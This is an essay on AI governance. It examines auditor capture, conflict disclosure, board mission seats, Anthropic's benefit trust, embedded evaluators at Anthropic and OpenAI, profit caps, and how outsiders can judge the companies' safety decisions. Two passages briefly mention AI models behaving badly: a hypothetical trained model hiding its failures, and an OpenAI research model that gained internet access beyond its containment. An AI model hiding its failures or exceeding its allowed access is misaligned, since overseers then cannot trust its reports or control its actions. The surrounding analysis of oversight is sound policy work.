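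This is somewhat unfair to the founders. The firm signs the contracts that look best, so even unbiased forecasts about those contracts will tend to be too optimistic (the optimizer's curse). If this made unbiased founders miss in the profitable direction 65% of the time, seven such misses out of eight would raise the board's suspicion only from 20% to 38%. The board can partly correct for this by also scoring claims about contracts the firm turned down, but only when another firm took the work and told people how it went. Unbiased founders should have been slightly too pessimistic about those contracts.

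The board should give less weight to forecasting misses that share a cause. If an industry-wide hiring freeze threw off five forecasts, they count as one miss. Whoever compiles the list of forecasts should work from dated documents, because the founders will mostly remember the claims that came true.

### How outsiders get captured

Founders who keep these records are judging their own decisions. Hiring an outsider helps, but perhaps less than people expect. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the term "moral seduction" for the gradual capture of professionals by the people who pay them. They were trying to explain how respectable accountants, without ever deciding to be corrupt, came to approve accounts they should have rejected.

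Suppose our founders pay an accountant $12,000 a year to keep the ledger. In the first year, a researcher spends two afternoons a week repairing the developer's environments, and the accountant lets the founders count that person as full-time on safety. The discrepancy is small, and the founders are pleasant people who worry about AI as much as anyone. The next year, they count three such researchers this way, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's ledger was wrong. Nobody has offered the accountant a bribe, and the accountant would have been insulted by one, but by the third year the accountant thinks this is how the firm counts.

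There is less direct evidence that a role biases people's judgement gradually than that it does so quickly. The experiments on auditors and hired agents showed bias in a single sitting, and a three-year experiment would be hard to run. But gradual bias is consistent with what those experiments found, including that people underestimate how much their role has influenced them.

The usual remedy is for the accountant to disclose the source of the fee to everybody. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. On jars worth between $10 and $30, those advisers exaggerated by roughly $4 more when the guessers knew about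 this incentive than when it was secret. The guessers allowed for the conflict, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than if they hadn't been told. The paper suggests that advisers exaggerate more because disclosure makes them feel freer to do so, and because they expect people to discount their advice.

Later results are mixed. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, since refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported that *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. The most encouraging result is from *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), where advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Many avoided one to have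 nothing to disclose, and their advice improved.

So our firm should disclose conflicts of interest but put most of its effort into avoiding them. The outsider could serve a single three-year term that the founders can't cut short, be paid by a donor, and agree not to work for the firm or the developer for two years afterwards. The larger AI organisations have been trying their own versions of this.

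### Directors and trustees with no stake

When Apollo Research became a company, it designated the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". It said that the directors in them must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate that lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI.

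The board had three seats at the time, so Kokotajlo had a third of the votes. The mission directors' share will fall to a fifth when the board has five seats, then return to a third when a second mission director fills the sixth. The mandate protects a director who votes against a profitable plan, but the other directors can still outvote them unless Apollo's rules provide a veto. In its announcement, Apollo didn't say who appoints, removes or pays mission directors, or what they can block, though it said it was still working on further safeguards.

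Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power. Its trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a gradually increasing number of the company's directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic designed the Trust to have five trustees and tied the growth of its power to dates and the amount of money raised. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

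Consulting the company on the choice of trustees gives it some influence over who oversees it, though less than appointing them would. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Trustees have used their power to appoint directors, but there seems to be no public example of the harder test, removing directors over something profitable.

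Formal power may not be enough. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law article on arrangements like these, Weiss argues that anyone a start-up can't survive without has a large say in its decisions, whatever its charter provides. Investors can hold back the next round of funding, a cloud company can withhold computing power, and a star founder can threaten to leave. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but they agreed to his return after five days, and three of the four who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

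Weiss uses an example to show that even a perfectly public-spirited controller may give in to an investor. A start-up could add a safety feature that would make its product worth 10 more to society, but its investor, who doesn't care about society, will close the firm unless it releases the product now. If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the controller releases it, because society would get 0 if the firm closed. Without the threat, the controller would have added the feature, and society would have got 15. If the product is worth −5 without the feature, the controller lets the firm close, and society loses the 5 that a safer version would have provided.

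The investor in this example has leverage only because the firm lacks cash. An independent director at our firm would face the same pressure if we ran out of cash, so the $300,000 reserve might protect that director's independence more than an extra vote would.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026), six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't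 veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The first results came in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

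METR was willing to contradict its host. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the report's private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a thoroughly captured evaluator would be unlikely to say.

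Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but a company could give it for hiding almost anything, so METR's right to reveal that the redactions happened is very important.

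Some critics think the arrangement can't work. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The essay also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the experiments on disclosure suggest that doing so doesn't remove the problem. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company it evaluates for access, and may lose that access after a harsh report.

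Accenture, Anthropic's other large evaluator, depends on the industry more directly. It earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when its clients are enthusiastic about the technology. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

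OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes narrower tasks for METR, Apollo, Goodfire and the non-profit lab Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions. Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish anything about models OpenAI uses only internally. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

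*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announces that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something alarming, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined.

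NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that only two of the four organisations evaluating OpenAI seem able to talk to its employees, and none can read its internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

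Commercial ties also complicate the choice of evaluators. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Apollo sells monitoring tools and has said that it wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of AI agents, which include OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out fees that depend on a result and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Those are good rules against bribery, but they do less against moral seduction, because the ban on such fees doesn't cover the hope of a future sale.

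### Profit caps

A cap on investors' returns is meant to weaken the motive to trade safety for revenue. OpenAI capped early investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with any excess going to the non-profit. Critics thought the cap was too high to change anyone's behaviour, and OpenAI dropped it when it restructured in 2025.

Weiss argues that even a lower cap would often be ineffective. Big technology companies invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology, to gain talent or to sell more cloud computing, and a cap on the value of their shares doesn't limit any of these benefits. A cloud company that owns part of a start-up and sells it computing power can also avoid the cap by taking its profit through the price of that computing power instead of through its shares.

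Caps may also make investors less patient. Stricter safety standards often require accepting lower profits today, and investors have less reason to do that for the sake of a very good future if they can't gain much from it. The commenter who thought OpenAI's cap encouraged long shots expected the opposite effect. Hardly any start-up has used a cap, so nobody has the evidence to settle this.

A cap on our founders' own gains from the contract, say $100,000 each, would need to include bonuses, consulting fees from the developer and any shares in the developer. No cap could limit the status they would gain from running a larger firm.

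| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | What it can block | What has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's mission directors | Not in Apollo's announcement | Not in Apollo's announcement | Nothing alone, unless Apollo's rules provide a veto | No public dispute so far |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Trustees have no stake in Anthropic | Some specific matters; otherwise it works by electing and removing directors | Appointments of directors |
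| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR | No fee for the November assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Nothing, but it can publish | The November 2026 reports |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI chose the organisations and approves Transluce's staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing | Nothing, but they can publish after redactions | Apollo and Transluce have yet to report |
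| Profit caps | The company sets the cap | Investors give up the excess | Large returns on shares, but no decisions | OpenAI used one, then dropped it |

The evaluators can publish their findings but can't block a company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight. Publication can still have some effect. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in the spring, METR expected the company to change the public version in line with METR's updated review.

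Our firm could give its outsider more power than any of these evaluators has, at little cost. The outsider would decide whether the firm had crossed a limit, and the board could overrule the outsider only by a unanimous vote with published reasons.

### What outsiders don't know, and how long they take

Founders often object that an outsider won't understand the work and will delay it. Weiss takes the concern about knowledge seriously, and distinguishes harm caused by managers who want the wrong thing from harm caused by managers who misjudge. A trustee who owns no shares is less likely to want the wrong thing, but may miss a danger that any of the company's engineers would notice. Replacing an expert who has a conflict of interest with an impartial person who lacks expertise could therefore make decisions worse.

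Outsiders lack this knowledge partly because they are kept out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who saw only a finished model shortly before its release couldn't have caught problems from much earlier in its development. METR's staff were already specialists, and they still needed about fifteen interviews and a lot of internal data to estimate Anthropic's speed-up. An outside director won't learn as much from reading a quarterly summary.

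How much an outsider needs to know also depends on the job. Deciding whether environments for honesty training are a good idea takes expertise, which our firm's reviewers and critic supplied before the board signed. Keeping the ledger mostly takes counting. The hardest item is the head of research's estimate of how much time the reused material saved, which the outsider can check by picking three entries from the list and asking the people who used them.

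At two days a quarter and $1,500 a day, the outsider costs $12,000 a year, which is 1% of the contract's annual profit. Delay could cost more, since a developer may not wait for the outsider's review. The board can give the outsider ten working days to object, after which the firm may go ahead. It can also exempt from this wait any decision that would stop harmful work sooner. If the trained model starts hiding its failures, the two researchers shouldn't need anyone's permission to stop.

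## Judging public decisions from outside: Anthropic and OpenAI

Most people who judge an AI company can't see its board discussions, accounts or draft memos. They can see its published policies, the dates on them, and what the company did next. They can use this record to ask which reasons the company gave, whether it gave them before the decision, and what would look different if the reasons were bad, but they can't establish whether anyone was sincere.

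An outsider can't judge a company's decision well from its stated reasons alone. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would not list its shares that year, and Sam Altman explained that listing would be unwise while its work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) was unfinished. Anthropic was preparing to list, and people familiar with its plans argued that this suited its safety commitments because a listed company has to disclose more and faces more outside scrutiny. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports both explanations. Each may be right for the company concerned, but evidently a company could defend either decision on safety grounds.

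### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

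On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, contains the fullest comparison of the two versions.

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training or release | No pledge to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever its rivals do |
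| Security strong enough to stop theft by most states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Later safety work | Required standards, mostly undefined | Detailed public goals, which aren't binding |
| Reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |

Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

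Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted slowly, and politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

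Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a surprisingly frank admission for a company, because it means that its own pledge had given staff a motive to misjudge their models.

### What Anthropic had named in advance

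A company can want to change course first and find good reasons later, so it matters what Anthropic had said earlier. In 2023, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

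Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This fairly describes the 2024 clause, but "always" is harder to defend because the 2023 footnote covered only an emergency. Neither provision mentioned inconclusive tests or slow governments, and Anthropic's February announcement didn't name a rival that had met the 2024 condition.

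Anthropic says that when it wrote the first policy, it recognised that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. It could have promised to pause only if governments were ready to hold its rivals to the same standard. That promise would have been weaker, and fewer people would have relied on it. A commenter under *responsible scaling policy v3* quotes an earlier essay whose author foresaw much the same problem, that responsible developers would keep if-then commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

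Some employees described the pledge as much firmer than it was. Oliver Habryka says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said staff could read early discussion of something like the new version from January 2025, about 13 months before the public heard of it. He thinks the earlier statements, including his own, showed poor judgement.

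Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because a company relying on the clause would be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk. They also hadn't expected Anthropic to pause. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and skip the new reporting.

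Mowshowitz agrees that dropping the pledge early was better than breaking it just before a release. But he still considers it a broken promise, one that people had relied on when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. He thinks Anthropic's later promises should be trusted less. One can hold both views, as Habryka does when he says that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should be held accountable for breaking its promises.

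### What would look different if the reasons were bad

Dropping the pledge is weak evidence either way. A company that couldn't solve the problem alone would have dropped it, and so would a company that had found it inconvenient. An outsider learns more from decisions the two companies would probably make differently.

| If rivals and governments were the real obstacle | If the pledge had become inconvenient | What Anthropic did |
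|---|---|---|
| It keeps the safeguards it can afford alone | It lets those slip too | It kept them in version 3.0 |
| It makes new binding promises where these are cheap | It prefers goals it can miss | It promised risk reports, but no minimum staff or spending for its safety goals |
| It fights for rules that bind everyone | It supports rules in general and weakens particular ones | Dario Amodei called for strict federal law, but Anthropic also circulated a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law |
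| It slows down when it can afford to | It finds that it never can | It delayed its next model in November |

This evidence doesn't rule out either explanation. The second row would have been the easiest for Anthropic to improve. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval to release any model above a certain capability. Neither measure depends on what rivals do, so the collective problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

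Critics also see a pattern across several years. Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. When that stopped being true, the scaling policy became the reason to trust the company, and then Anthropic dropped the policy's central pledge. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic may never strictly have promised to stay behind the frontier, but the sequence still resembles the founders who replace each failed reason with a new one. Anthropic could answer that it learned from experience, which would be more convincing if some of its revisions had made the policy stricter at a cost to the business. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the policy had reached that version by July, so outsiders have several more revisions to check.

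### The November statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say that the company is racing to build self-improving AI, "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

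"Quietly" is the wrong word for the February change, because Anthropic announced it in a long post and *Time* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it. Another charge is better supported. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which the company expected to lose to its rivals without self-improving AI. Amodei would answer that a careful company does more good at the frontier, but whether that is true is a separate question from whether the prospectus is consistent with the warnings.

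The critics have interests too. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Guillaume Verdon founded the chip company Extropic and a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. People like these could gain if customers left Anthropic, or lose from regulation it supports. A campaigning charity benefits from attention, which was easier to get on the eve of the largest share offering on record. But Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, also signed, and they have no obvious commercial interest. The signatories also disagree about what should happen to AI, so no single policy goal can explain why they all signed.

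Accusations of self-interest can also go too far. Some commentators treat AI companies' warnings of catastrophe as a scheme to raise their share prices or shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that money didn't create Amodei's belief that AI is dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that money hasn't influenced his belief that Anthropic should be among the first to build it, because he now has an enormous financial interest in that being true.

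Nate Soares, who also signed the statement, proposes a standard that doesn't require guessing at motives. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argues that if circumstances force people to build superintelligence, those people have an even greater duty to change the circumstances. In the spring, Williams and Freund made a milder version of this point about regulation. Outsiders can observe how hard a company pushes for binding rules and which rules it opposes.

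### When a costly action is good evidence

In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the February policy change and the draft bill. Amodei replied at length. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he described the spending as ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

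Amodei also gave his own list of choices that helped safety and cost the company money. Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its hacking-capable model Mythos, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies, supported controls on chip exports and clashed with the Department of War. It had also contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

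Economists have a way to think about such lists. In 1973, Michael Spence showed that employers could learn something about a worker's ability from a degree, even if it taught the worker nothing, so long as less able workers found it harder to get one. A company's action is informative in the same way if a company with other priorities wouldn't have taken it.

Let *c* be what the action costs, *b* what it brings the company in sales, recruits or goodwill, and *s* how much the company values the added safety, all in dollars. A company interested only in money acts if *b* is greater than *c*. A company that also cares about safety acts if *b* + *s* is greater than *c*. The action therefore distinguishes the two only when

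*b* < *c* < *b* + *s*.

Outsiders can infer how much a company values safety only from actions on which it expects to lose money overall. If it expected an action to cost *c* and win *b* of business, they can infer that it valued the safety at *c* − *b* or more. They could infer nothing about that value from an action that cost $50 million and won $60 million of business.

Outsiders can't observe *b* or *c* exactly, so they have to think in probabilities. Suppose they start out 50% confident that a company will give up money for safety, and a company willing to do so would take a certain action 80% of the time. If a purely commercial company would take that action 60% of the time, seeing it raises their confidence to 57%. If a purely commercial company would take it only 10% of the time, their confidence rises to 89%.

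Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude does well on this test. Anthropic wanted a written promise that the military wouldn't use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The $200 million contract at stake was only about 2% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which Huxiu puts at $9 billion. By September 2026, annualised revenue was above $60 billion and the same sum was about 0.3% of it. The refusal was costly because of the threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, since nobody could know how many other customers that would drive away. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will defend those two limits, but not that it would slow down its research.

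Other items on Amodei's list were more useful to the business. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, which Anthropic already had. Strict biological safeguards harm the business by annoying some legitimate customers every day, but they also protect it from the ruinous scandal of an attack planned with its product. A gift of 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion at the share offering's $1.5 trillion valuation. But giving away stock doesn't slow the company down, so it is stronger evidence of generosity than of caution.

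Amodei's strategy makes the evidence harder to interpret. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices attract recruits, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. Rivals then copy it, in what he calls a "race to the top". If he is right, responsible practices help a company commercially. That is good for safety, but a purely commercial company would adopt them too, so each practice becomes weaker evidence of Anthropic's priorities the more his strategy succeeds.

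Amodei and Calvin also each chose their own examples. A company that makes 200 decisions a year involving some trade between safety and money, and chooses safety in only 5% of them, can still publish an impressive list of ten. Calvin's list has the same weakness, because he was looking for reasons to worry. The two lists are therefore not enough to check Amodei's claim that his examples "far outweigh" Calvin's. Mowshowitz, who has no stake in either list, accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive, but thinks other considerations, some of them not public, forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

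### The pause announced on 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. He said the delay would last at least six weeks, "from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment.

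News reports differed on what Anthropic had put on hold. CNN's Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, mentioned paused launches among the company's voluntary measures but focused on the training delay. The difference matters because a company that holds back a finished model gives up sales now, whereas one that delays training can keep selling its existing models and falls behind competitors later.

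Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up almost half of it. However, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, a gain of roughly $105 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors may have liked the lower risk of a disaster, or reacted to something else, but they clearly didn't think the delay would do the company much harm. Anthropic made the decision before it could know how the market would react, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay was a commercial move.

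The announcement was also well timed to answer the critics, and some of the work would be worth doing for commercial reasons. Better security, for example, protects the company's most valuable property, the trained model, from theft.

The staff transfers are probably better evidence. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to safety and security work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These people could have been making the next model more profitable, and outsiders can ask in a year how many are still doing safety work.

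The delay is in tension with what Anthropic said earlier in the year. In February its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models, and the company told investors in its prospectus that it would not slow down on its own. By November it was slowing down on its own, at least briefly. A supporter can say that the company never needed a pledge to be careful, while a critic can say that if it can slow down alone after all, the case for dropping the pledge was weaker than it seemed. Version 3.0 offers some support to the first view, because it allows stricter measures when Anthropic has a clear lead.

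A delay can also cost a company a lot and still do little for safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

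In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. He didn't define either condition, and a six-week pause is neither clearly extended nor clearly short. Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative, because Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. If a rival releases a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic still waits because a safeguard has failed its test, few people could say it gave up little. If it resumes on schedule and shows what had improved, that would be some evidence that the time was well spent. If it resumes without explanation, outsiders will be no better able to judge the delay than they are now.

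### OpenAI's argument about spare computing power

In February 2023, Altman set out OpenAI's strategy in an essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems generally smarter than humans. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest if AGI arrived soon and then improved slowly. One reason was that an earlier arrival would probably leave "less of a compute overhang", meaning less spare computing power that could suddenly make AI far more capable.

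The argument assumes that chips become more plentiful whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI. If researchers learn how to build it only after chips have become plentiful, they can immediately run it on an enormous number of them. An earlier discovery would leave them waiting for more chips, which gives society time to adapt. By this argument, building AGI sooner is safer only if doing so doesn't greatly increase the supply of chips.

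OpenAI then set out to increase the supply of chips. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. That November, Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Someone mainly worried about a large stock of chips at the moment of discovery would be unlikely to spend money this way.

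The best reply is that chips in use aren't spare. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2023 the world had enough AI chips for a training run 1,000 times larger than the largest so far. The stock of chips then grows 20-fold, but the largest run grows 200-fold. Developers can now scale up only 100-fold before they run out of chips, so there is less room for a sudden jump even though there are far more chips.

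This works for a jump that comes from larger training runs, but much less well for one that comes from a better method. If somebody finds a way to run models ten times more efficiently, the discovery can spread to every suitable chip, and a world with 20 times as many chips can run 20 times as many copies. Developers can also move chips from serving customers to research if the research becomes valuable enough.

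OpenAI could add that its rivals would have bought the chips anyway. That may be true of chips already in production, but much less so of new factories and data centres that exist because OpenAI promised to pay for them. This would also be a new argument that needs its own evidence.

Altman had reasons for wanting AGI early besides the argument about spare computing power. He also wrote in 2023 that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman agreed within hours, according to Huxiu. His agreement is consistent with the 2023 essay and counts in his favour. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how its own purchases affect the overhang. A company that still relied on the overhang argument would want that estimate, and OpenAI could say so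 if it has stopped relying on it.

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August, as Axios reported, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

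The second pause is fairly weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and a purely commercial company whose model had escaped containment would probably also pause to fix the problem, if only to avoid lawsuits. The lasting changes are stronger evidence. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which presumably slows some work every day, even after the news coverage has ended.

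OpenAI's pause is better evidence of how the company makes decisions, because it changed what it was doing when new evidence arrived, as a justified decision requires. No incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it more informative about the company's willingness to make a sacrifice but harder to connect to any particular evidence. Neither lasted long enough to show what the company would do if waiting meant losing its position.

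The 2023 essay's argument implies that pausing also carries a safety risk, because chips keep accumulating. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would grow by about 2% during an 11-day pause, which hardly matters, but to eight times its size during a three-year pause. Anyone who still accepts the argument should therefore want a long pause in training to come with a limit on new chips.

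### What outsiders can't know, and what would help

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had kept its pledge or OpenAI had bought fewer chips, and better disclosure wouldn't change that. Outsiders also don't know what the companies considered and rejected, how much revenue forecasts influenced the discussion, or whether the people who objected had any chance of changing the decision. Companies could disclose much of this, though not always to everyone.

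Some of the evidence already exists. Mowshowitz mentions that Karnofsky has a document setting out when he would favour a unilateral pause. Publishing it might reveal secrets or invite arguments about its wording, but he could give a dated copy to an outside evaluator, who would later report whether the conditions had arisen and what Anthropic did. OpenAI could likewise give an evaluator a dated record of the level of spare computing power at which it would no longer think that sooner is safer.

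Companies could also publish every quarter how many staff and how much computing power they assign to safety work, using definitions they fix in advance. Outsiders could then easily follow Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people. For each change to a safety policy, a company could say when someone first proposed it, whether it makes the rules stricter or looser, and which earlier promise it replaces. Thirteen months of internal discussion before a company drops a pledge would be less of a problem if the people relying on the pledge knew it was under review.

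The most useful disclosure would be a complete record of one kind of decision. A company could list every model launch in a year and, for each one, say whether its safety staff asked for a delay, how long they wanted, and how long they got. It could withhold technical details and still show how often it put safety first when that was expensive. An evaluator with access to internal messages could check that the company hadn't left out requests it refused.
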